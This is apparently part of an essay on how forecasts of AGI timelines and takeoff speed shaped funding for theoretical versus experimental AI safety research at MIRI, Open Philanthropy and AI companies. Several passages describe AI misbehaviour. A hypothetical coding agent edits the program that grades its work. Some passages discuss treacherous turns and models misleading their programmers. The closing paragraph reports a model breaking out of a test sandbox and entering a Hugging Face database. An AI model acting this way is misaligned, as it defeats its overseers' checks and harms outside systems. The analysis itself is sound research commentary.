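Soares defended theory in this exchange by saying that existing systems were too unlike AGI, not that takeoff would be too fast for experiments. Someone who reasoned as he did should become more interested in experiments as AI systems become more like AGI, even if they still expect a fast takeoff.

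### Shorter timelines in 2017

MIRI began to move that way in 2016 with its machine-learning agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that alignment would probably need both theoretical and applied research. They wanted much stronger guarantees than most engineers ask for, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain point.

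The following year MIRI announced that its senior staff had changed their minds about timelines. On average, its researchers now thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. The senior staff still disagreed with each other, and as a group they gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not having arrived by then. They noted that AI was attracting more money and talent, and that leading companies openly said they were trying to build AGI. They were also impressed that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best within a few months, without any major new idea. This suggested that fewer breakthroughs remained than MIRI had thought.

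MIRI said the new timelines changed its research priorities because they made some research less likely to produce useful results in time and made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning. It planned to spend the year on new, exploratory research and to keep this work private until at least late 2017. Publishing might help others build AGI sooner, and if the work stayed private, researchers would not have to weigh that risk for every result. MIRI also began hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas quickly. It planned to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, up from a budget of $1.75 million the year before.

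Soares's forecasts for the public research show how much of the effort was going elsewhere. He scored progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Area of public research | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and by agents that are part of the world they study | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an AI can trust smarter successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
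| Tolerating designers' errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the machine-learning agenda fell within the last two areas, where Soares expected only limited progress, so the shorter timelines did not lead to a burst of public work on machine learning. His forecasts also partly reflected how difficult the problems were. Work on decision theory continued as before.

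MIRI did not report any change in its view of takeoff. Its list of existing essays on topics it planned to write about included one by Daniel Dewey on ending the risk from a fast takeoff. AlphaGo's sudden rise could also have supported a faster takeoff, but MIRI used it only as evidence about timelines. This makes 2017 a useful case, because MIRI's timelines changed while its view of takeoff apparently did not. Its research then moved towards programming, as the usual account would predict. But MIRI said it was already heading that way for various reasons, and its machine-learning agenda came before the new forecast. The change in timelines probably sped up a shift that was already under way.

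In December 2017, MIRI described how it thought the world might get through the arrival of AGI safely. Developers would have to choose designs they could understand in detail, because most other designs would take years to make safe afterwards. Some readers took this to mean that MIRI planned to build AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI was trying to find out what makes a design easy to align, so that developers could choose well.

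That plan gives theory an earlier deadline than AGI itself. The results have to arrive before the leading companies commit to a design, unless those companies are willing to start again. Takeoff speed also matters, because a company might survive a delay of several years in a gradual takeoff but not in one that lasts a few months.

### From private research to public warnings

MIRI later called 2017 a transitional year, in which it started projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained the new research, asked software engineers to apply, and defended keeping results private by default. He called the goal "deconfusion", roughly, learning to think clearly about a subject people do not yet have the right concepts for. The new projects are hard to classify as either theory or experiment, since engineers were now writing programs to gain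 the understanding that theorists had sought with proofs. Some of the older theory remained public. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentions *Embedded Agency*, a series on how an agent can reason about a world that contains it.

By 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky felt that their alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction they wanted MIRI to focus on. A MIRI staff member explained that some projects were still producing results and some researchers were continuing with them. But MIRI's leaders thought AGI timelines were too short "relative to those projects' rates of progress to date".

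This is almost a pure case of the deadline effect, except that the research was also going more slowly than MIRI's leaders had hoped. If it had gone faster, they might have continued it even with the same timelines.

Short timelines also did not persuade MIRI to join the researchers experimenting on language models. According to the same staff member, MIRI thought nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on unrealistically optimistic assumptions, such as that the first decisive AI systems would be safe by default. MIRI wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, including unlikely ones, and offered to help fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope".

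In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put policy and public communication before research, and that it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

These changes are consistent with expecting short timelines and a fast takeoff, since someone who expects both can still try to delay advanced AI. A 20-year international halt would make a 15-year research programme worth starting again, so MIRI's turn to policy does not mean that it had stopped believing in theory.

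But people who expect a gradual takeoff could reach the same conclusion if they thought alignment was hard enough. In the 2022 explanation, the staff member mentioned timelines and slow progress but not takeoff speed. An editor of MIRI's 2025 explainer even doubted that the difference between fast and gradual takeoff should affect what people do. MIRI's later history is therefore good evidence that timelines influenced its choices, but much weaker evidence that takeoff speed did.

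### What the donors said

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of MIRI's most important supporters, gave the clearest early statement from a donor. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a phone call and emails in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, questioned him about the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part in the call.

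Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution so far was pointing out the problem, but he wanted it to work on practical tools, such as an automatic tripwire that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He also mentioned decision theory, which he thought researchers would need to make an AI safe if it could rewrite its own program.

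He put the chance that people would die in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a "hard takeoff" this century in the same range. He said such takeoffs were dangerous because people could not correct or reverse them. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient tries whatever might work. He accepted that an unknown amount of time would pass before anyone needed the tools. This is almost exactly the reasoning that the usual account attributes to donors.

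Karnofsky objected that even if a powerful AI appeared overnight, it might not be the kind that rewrites itself. He imagined one that worked like Google Maps and only reported the best way to reach a goal, leaving people to decide whether to follow the advice. Tallinn replied that someone could easily attach a simple program that carried out its answers. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be dangerous, but mainly because a greedy or malicious person could use it to seize power, which the institute's research would do nothing to prevent.

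Karnofsky also expected people working with increasingly capable software to overtake the institute long before a fully independent AI existed. They could study the same questions and quickly discover everything the institute had found and much more. He compared its research to designing Facebook before the internet. Amodei worried that the institute's concepts were so vague that they might not apply to the AI that was eventually built.

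Tallinn accepted that the research might be useless, but he thought it had a real chance of helping and that, with so much at stake, this was enough to justify funding it. That reasoning works well for someone who sees few alternatives, and at the time he could name only a handful of research groups that took safety seriously. It is less convincing once there are many other safety projects to fund, because most of them also have some chance of helping.

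The two people in this exchange disagreed about funding theory, but not much about whether AI might become powerful overnight. They differed over what such an AI would be like and whether anyone could prepare for it so far ahead. Similarly, Soares and his critics later disagreed about how much they could learn from existing systems.

It is harder to know what smaller donors believed. MIRI's 2018 fundraiser collected $946,981 from 345 people, passing its first target of $500,000 but falling short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). The average gift was about $2,700. The fundraiser opened four days after MIRI said it would keep most new results private, so these donors were paying for research they might never be able to read. Some of them may have shared Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, but they must also have trusted MIRI's judgement a great deal.

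Grants made through a fund reflect the donors' beliefs less directly. Tallinn later gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several advisers to compare applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and lets its managers choose the recipients. An adviser may recommend theorists because they are talented or short of money, whatever the adviser thinks about takeoff. A grant from either fund therefore supports the usual account only if the people who chose it gave takeoff or timelines as a reason.

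## Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2025

Open Philanthropy funded both theorists and experimenters and explained many of its choices in public, so it is a good test of the usual account. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director in 2016, had questioned Jaan Tallinn about MIRI's research five years earlier. The table sorts the reasons Open Philanthropy gave. The column for takeoff speed includes any worry that AI might improve, or become dangerous, too suddenly for people to react.

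| Decision | Timelines | Takeoff speed | How AGI will be built | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: $1.2 million alongside the Future of Life Institute | Human-level AI plausible this century | None | Too early to know what will matter, so fund variety | Starting a new academic field |
| 2016: making AI risk a priority | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Rapid progress would leave society less prepared | Deep learning and a few breakthroughs might be enough | Few other donors |
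| 2016: $500,000 to MIRI | Its theory is especially unlikely to help if AI comes within 20 years and... | None | ...comes through deep learning | Unimpressive papers, but unusual ideas and past contributions |
| 2017: $3.75 million to MIRI | None | None | None | A very positive outside review |
| 2019: $2.65 million to MIRI | None new | None | None new | A committee's judgement |
| 2021: call for work on deep learning | AI might do most work later this century | Some dangers might appear suddenly | Large neural networks | None |
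| 2025: $40 million technical call | Human-level AI possible within a decade | AI may accelerate beyond human level, but theory has time if this takes many years | Language-model agents | What the evaluators know about |

MIRI's staff read the 2016 and 2019 pages about their grants before publication. That may have made the pages more tactful, although the 2016 page is blunt.

### A new field and a 20-year forecast

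In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI planned to award about $6 million in a first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, thought Musk's money would not cover all the good applications and added $1,186,000. The 37 funded projects included one at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values and one at Carnegie Mellon University on making AI systems explain their decisions.

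GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the reasons. Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century", and did not discuss how quickly it might improve after that. It considered the field too young for anyone to be confident about which research would matter, so it welcomed variety. It also did not want talented academics to come away discouraged from the first formal call for proposals in AI safety.

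FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the round included fairly little work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

By spring 2016, Open Philanthropy had a more definite forecast. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a looser definition than the one Toby Ord used in 2026. He described the 10 percent estimate as moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

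Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts because he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers he knew well. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought it possible that deep learning, plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, would be enough to produce transformative AI. His forecast therefore depended on a belief about how transformative AI would be built, and he drew on the same researchers for both.

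Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he used to think AI would change so much before it became transformative that any technical safety work done now would probably be irrelevant. The forecast that transformative AI might be only 20 years away made this objection seem much weaker to him. He had also learned of problems that seemed worth studying regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

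Karnofsky's beliefs about AI timelines made him more willing to fund technical research of every kind. His list of promising problems included both making machine learning more transparent and robust and developing a better theoretical understanding of what properties a powerful AI should have. He preferred work that would help in many scenarios to work that relied on a precise prediction.

Karnofsky discussed takeoff speed only briefly. He wrote that the risks would be greater if AI improved rapidly and unexpectedly, because society would find it harder to prepare. He thought this could happen if a few breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses, a possibility that also made him take a 20-year timeline seriously. He drew no conclusion from takeoff speed about theoretical or empirical research.

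### The 2016 review of MIRI

Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research to help decide how much to give it. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra employee might contribute. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

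Four technical advisers, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, took part, with two reviewing each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. No outside reviewers assessed the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, assessed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

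Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results amounted to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may well have been true, but it also meant that the funder could learn very little from a poor review.

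The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk. Open Philanthropy reported "a strong consensus" that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

This statement is the closest the review came to the usual account, and it combines a date with a method. It would not apply if AI arrived in 15 years through an entirely different approach, or if deep learning succeeded after 40 years. The advisers' judgement also was not about takeoff speed, since they could have held it whether they expected superintelligence to follow transformative AI in a week or a decade.

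Nor can the judgement explain the whole decision. Karnofsky's forecast of at least 10 percent left up to 90 percent for later dates or for no transformative AI at all. Suppose that the chance was exactly 10 percent, and that safety research was worth five times as much if AI came within 20 years as it was otherwise. The early scenario would then account for

0.1 × 5 ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1),

or about 36 percent of the expected value of typical safety research. A project that was useless in that scenario would lose a lot, but could keep most of its value. The advisers' more general doubts about relevance, and the slow progress they saw, must have mattered too.

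Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Its reasons for giving anything were mostly unrelated to forecasts. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research was better than it looked, other donors were unlikely to pay for it.

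Open Philanthropy also valued having people in the field who expected standard methods to fail, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right values. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. Open Philanthropy saw some chance that MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda would produce better work, but wasn't sure MIRI had any special advantage in research so close to the mainstream. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some AI researchers off the subject.

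### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

In 2017, Dewey published his own view of the main part of agent foundations, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". MIRI argued that people may be unable to intervene once an AI is powerful enough, that small design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many of them. Dewey thought this basic argument was reasonable and agreed that existing theories of reasoning and decision-making were unsatisfactory.

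Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to a real system. He could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in an actual AI. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker than what MIRI was promising. He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25 percent. Like the advisers, he linked his view of the method to timelines. He thought the theory was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would then be more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

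He then lowered the estimate because so few AI researchers were enthusiastic. He considered whether MIRI's unfamiliar style had put them off. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance but had won few supporters. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as making AI willing to accept correction, so he doubted that style explained much. He ended up estimating about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research.

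Allowing for other research reduced the figure to about 10 percent. Dewey was most hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such an AI would not need to understand human values perfectly. With even a rough understanding, it should recognize that people would not approve of being killed, and it could ask for guidance in unfamiliar situations. He thought this approach fitted existing AI research well but admitted that his arguments for it were loose.

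One of those arguments depends on continuity. Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory exposed designers to unforeseen problems, some of the resulting failures would appear early, in systems too weak to do enormous damage. Researchers could notice them and go back to the theory. He accepted that a treacherous turn would give no such warning, and that other failures might be too rare, too late or too unclear to point researchers to the missing theory.

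Dewey did not mention takeoff speed, but it matters to his argument, as it does to Jan Kulveit's similar one, because early warnings help only if researchers then have time to act on them. In Dewey's case, they would have to develop the theory they had skipped. If that took 15 years, as Andrew Critch had estimated, even a takeoff of several years would be too short unless the warnings came long before AGI.

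Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that Dewey's summary of the argument was decent but put too much weight on unforeseen problems. MIRI thought it could foresee many of the ways AI would go wrong. For example, an AI might learn a goal that matches the intended one only while it is weak, or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Soares expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many such failures at once.

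He compared early design mistakes to a decision programmers made in the early 1970s about how the C language marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor at the time but was still causing security flaws decades later. He also said that a flawed AGI project would probably fail without causing a catastrophe, either because the system would not work or because the team would easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable amount of time.

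Soares also expected developers to see many failures before it was too late, so Dewey's point about early warnings does not really answer him. They disagreed about whether developers could then learn what was missing and supply it. Dewey thought they could, but Soares thought this kind of understanding would be very hard to put together late in a project. Takeoff speed should matter a great deal here because it helps determine how much time developers would have, but neither of them said how much time they expected.

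Some of Dewey's other considerations had nothing to do with AI's future. He expected most of the value of the funder's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers. MIRI's theoretical work was poorly suited to this because it attracted so few machine-learning researchers. But it was also the work that other funders and researchers were most likely to neglect. MIRI could also use more money at once, while most other grants in the field took up a lot of staff time. Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding an expansion of its theoretical work.

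### Why support for MIRI grew

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. No outsider had been able to examine that result the year before. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not normally give another research group so much because of one review, but this one addressed its earlier difficulty in judging the quality of MIRI's work.

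Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. By 2017 it had made several other AI safety grants, so a grant to MIRI stood out less.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's work because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had become more convinced that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Tallinn had defended his support for MIRI in much the same way in 2011. Open Philanthropy did not say that its timelines had lengthened or that it now feared a faster takeoff, and MIRI's timelines had become shorter in the year of the grant.

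In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant to MIRI, which came to $2,652,500 after an increase that November. It saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before. A committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The grant supplemented the one from 2017, so MIRI received about $2.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy while the two overlapped. Shortly before this, MIRI had decided to keep most of its new results private.

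These grants don't fit the usual account well. Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected little from MIRI's theoretical work if AI arrived early and was built with deep learning. Open Philanthropy still increased its support, because of one expert's favorable opinion and the appeal of funding a neglected long shot.

### Experiments on deep learning

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research that used deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million over up to two years. Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, and Asya Bergal wrote the statement of beliefs in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. They thought it plausible that later this century AI would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people, and said they were focusing on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks.

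The timeline in this statement is looser than Karnofsky's 20 years, but the preference for experiments is much stronger. That suggests the belief about method influenced funding more than the belief about timelines did, although Beckstead and Bergal may have privately expected AI sooner than they needed to say.

The call invited work in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, finding ways for people to give better feedback on tasks that are hard to judge, studying how neural networks work inside, and making AI more truthful and honest. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised on the MIRI review, helped write the first (abergal, 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*), and Ajeya Cotra helped write the second.

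Beckstead and Bergal took the possibility of a treacherous turn seriously and quoted Bostrom's warning about it. Open Philanthropy responded by funding experiments that might detect or prevent such behaviour, although people often use the warning to argue for theory. It also requested measurements of risks, and was especially interested in those that might appear suddenly across the world because they would leave little time to react.

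Open Philanthropy was also paying its own staff to forecast AI. The 2021 call cites Cotra's work from 2020 and Tom Davidson's from 2021 to support its claim about AI and labour. Davidson's model of takeoff speed came later, so it cannot have influenced this call. The model's three-year median could have been used afterwards to argue for funding experiments, but the 2025 technical call gives no probability for a fast or gradual takeoff. The published reasons for individual grants do not show that the staff's forecasts guided them.

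### Theory in the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for the chance that AI would be able to do most of knowledge workers' tasks in a few years.

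Open Philanthropy gave two motives. The first was to make language-model agents safe at around human level, mostly by looking for their worst behaviour, creating misaligned models in the laboratory and improving ways to monitor agents. The second was to find methods that would still work on superintelligence. Open Philanthropy expected human-level AI to be able to do AI research, which might make AI far more capable than humans. Many existing methods would then fail, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people checking it. Open Philanthropy thought that solving this would take fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI behaves.

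This is the clearest example of Open Philanthropy using something like takeoff to justify theoretical research. The argument applied whether takeoff was fast or slow, because a superintelligence could outsmart its overseers just as well if it arrived after ten years as after ten weeks.

In a footnote, Open Philanthropy considered whether such research could be ready in time, given that fundamental work often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought the research might be ready "if AI systems take many years to reach dangerously superhuman capabilities" or if society deliberately slows development. The usual reason given for funding theory is fear of a fast takeoff, whereas here a slow approach to superintelligence would give theorists time to finish. Both can be right, because a fast takeoff makes advance theory more necessary but less likely to be ready. The "many years" also seem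 to be counted from 2025, so the footnote is partly about timelines.

If AI instead kept improving quickly, the funder hoped that AI assistants could do much of the fundamental research, and that starting that research early would help the assistants begin sooner. It therefore had an argument for funding theory whether it expected fast or slow progress.

Theory was still a small part of the call. Four of its 21 research areas left substantial room for theoretical or conceptual work. The funder marked eight of the 21 as favourites and warned that persuading it to fund three others would be hard.

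| Area | What researchers would study | Funder's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | How to calculate the chance of a harmful output that is too rare to find by sampling | Favourite |
| Inductive biases | Why training produces some kinds of AI and not others that would fit the data equally well | Interested |
| Conceptual clarity | What the main risks are, which research could reduce them, and what agency and intelligence are | High bar |
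| New approaches to superintelligence | Entirely new agendas for aligning AI far more capable than people | High bar |

The first area shows why testing may not be enough. Suppose a model does something terrible on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, but if people sent the model a billion similar requests a day, it would happen about once a day. Researchers hope to estimate such small probabilities from the model's internal workings. They can check their methods on events common enough to count directly, so they can run experiments even on this theoretical problem.

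Open Philanthropy's guide to applicants, the *TAIS RFP*, says that thorough experiments are generally more sensible than mathematics when they can answer a question about existing language models. The funder made an exception for questions that would require searching every possible input or output, and thought theory might become more necessary as AI improved and people had more reason to distrust what it told them. It required theorists working on inductive biases to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims, and wanted them to test small models first and then language models as early as possible.

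Open Philanthropy placed research on agency, the topic closest to MIRI's old programme, under conceptual clarity. It described past progress on agency as extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, partly because the research concerned systems that did not yet exist. It said the whole area had long been more appealing than tractable and that its staff might be unable to tell good proposals from bad ones. It also admitted that its 21 research areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. A theorist could therefore have missed out on funding because the evaluators knew too little about the subject, even if the evaluators shared the theorist's beliefs about timelines and takeoff.

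### Counting the grants

Open Philanthropy's public database does not label projects as theoretical or experimental, so its grants give only a rough idea of how much theory it supported. The 2021 call is the easiest to count because the funder listed its recipients by research direction. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists awards totaling $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy later revised to $15.7 million. Of the 23 recipients named, eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, five on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and two on measuring or forecasting risks, with one under "other". There was no category for theory, though some projects may have included it, since the call also invited researchers to develop better definitions of truthfulness.

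*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI grants, mostly by their titles, and warned that some classifications were wrong. It found $28 million for technical safety, of which 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The remaining $9 million or so covered theory, interpretability, robustness, training new researchers and everything else, so theory received less than a third of the technical safety funding, and probably far less.

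In the same count, technical funding apart from evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports roughly $25 million for benchmarks of language-model agents, compared with about $19 million in the count, which covered only part of 2024. The shift towards benchmarks doesn't fit either side of the usual account very well, because benchmarks are empirical but mainly measure how capable AI is becoming, which helps with forecasting takeoff and timelines more than with making any particular system safe.

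In a third count, of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy lists from around early 2025, two were mainly theoretical, judging by their titles and descriptions. One funded research at the University of Texas at Austin on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The other was $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a research group that, according to Open Philanthropy, uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how training data and a model's design affect its behaviour in new situations.

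The list gives no amount for the Texas project. The other 24 grants total about $27.9 million, of which Timaeus received 5.6 percent. But most of the money went to policy, forecasting and training, which are neither theory nor experiment. Four grants for benchmarks and other measures of AI's abilities came to about $0.8 million, roughly half of what Timaeus received.

These 25 grants are a small sample. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the funder made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. The list probably ended before the funder made most of the awards from its $40 million call. For example, Good Ventures lists a later $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research to help outside researchers with technical projects related to the call.

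## AI companies and the case for learning from real systems

AI companies fund much of the empirical work in AI safety by paying their own researchers. Unlike Open Philanthropy, which explained its grant choices, they seldom explain why they chose one project over another, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published their general reasoning. Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* in 2023, and OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment* in early 2025. That April, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's approach. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, later gave a more worried account of where OpenAI stood.

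| | Timing | Takeoff | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Very large effects, perhaps "in the coming decade" | AI that helps with AI research could make the transition "especially swift" | Stay in "close contact with our object of study" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AGI starts to transform the world "within a few years" | The first AGI is "just one point along a series of systems" | Learn from the current system how to make the next one safe |
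| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Progress may accelerate, but without "large discontinuous jumps" | Keep testing, and prefer methods that fit existing models |
| Pachocki, 2026 | Much more capable systems in the next few years | Further jumps at least as large as recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development | Checking alignment by experiment may matter even more than the alignment methods |

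All four favour experiments, but only OpenAI's 2025 account rests mainly on continuity.

### What each company means by continuity

OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, people could only practise for that moment, and should treat weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI said it initially held back GPT-2, its 2019 language model, for this reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that releasing them "aids rather than opposes safety", because each one shows what to fix in the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes an earlier wording in which OpenAI called the old caution "disproportionate", which comes closer to calling it a mistake.

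In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), MIRI asked what OpenAI meant by "continuous". Continuous progress can still be fast, and OpenAI did not say how long it expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take. OpenAI's argument therefore gives a reason to expect intermediate systems, but not to expect enough time to study them.

Shah and colleagues treat these as separate questions. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process. They considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but wrote that it was "unclear that they will be ready in time". Here a company gives the deadline effect as a reason for preferring experiments.

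They also think AI might automate research and set off runaway growth, which would leave very little time to notice problems and react, so they propose having AI do more of the safety work. They assume continuity, by which they mean that general ability will not leap ahead unless compute and research effort do too. They use this assumption to justify testing their methods as they go and planning only for the next few increases in scale. They explicitly do not assume any limit on how fast those increases come.

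AI progress can be continuous and still leave safety researchers little time. Suppose they plan for the next three tenfold increases in effective compute. At one increase a year, roughly the pace Davidson found for the 2010s and early 2020s, they have three years. If progress is equally continuous but ten times as fast, they have less than four months, barely enough to retrain a large model once.

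Google DeepMind's plan is also limited to AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It assumes that developers will keep using current methods. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new approach replaced those methods, as Steven Byrnes expects.

Unlike OpenAI, which recommended experiments because progress is smooth, Anthropic recommended them partly because some progress is abrupt. In 2023, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. It expected overall performance to improve predictably with compute, but wrote that large models differ from small ones in "sudden, unpredictable changes", and gave this as a reason to experiment on the largest models available. If a model can acquire new behaviour abruptly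 as it grows, researchers cannot learn enough from small ones.

Anthropic's more basic reason was that scientists seldom make rapid progress without studying their subject directly. Theorists long feared that neural networks would get stuck in poor solutions during training, but this problem mattered much less than they expected. They also failed to foresee that tiny changes to an image could make a network misread it. The argument for studying real systems would apply regardless of when AGI arrived or how fast takeoff was. Anthropic still saw a place for theory, but thought good experiments often make it possible. Its later Frontier Safety Roadmap puts more weight on timing. In it, Anthropic says that it expects AI to improve rapidly "in the coming years" and that it must prepare quickly.

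Pachocki also prefers experiments because he expects theory to come too late. He wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and that it probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Yet he expects large jumps in capability. Short timelines and distrust of untested theory therefore seem to explain the companies' preference for experiments better than a belief in slow takeoff.

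### The cycle of testing and repair

Suppose a company is building an agent that writes software. It trains a model, partly by having another AI score the model's behaviour against written rules. Researchers then test whether the model cheats when it has the chance, for instance by editing the program that marks its work, and find that it sometimes does. They study its actions and written reasoning and trace the fault to a reward that counted only the marks. They change the reward, retrain the model and test it again. When the results are good enough, the company releases the model and watches for faults the tests missed. Researchers turn those faults into tests for the next model.

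OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the tools for learning from real systems: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which investigators try to expose bad behaviour.

The cycle works only if faults appear before they are catastrophic and a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 offer uncomfortable support for the first premise. During an internal safety test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of an isolated environment and used a previously unknown security flaw to enter a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese report on AI research, the model carried out more than 17,000 operations before anyone noticed.

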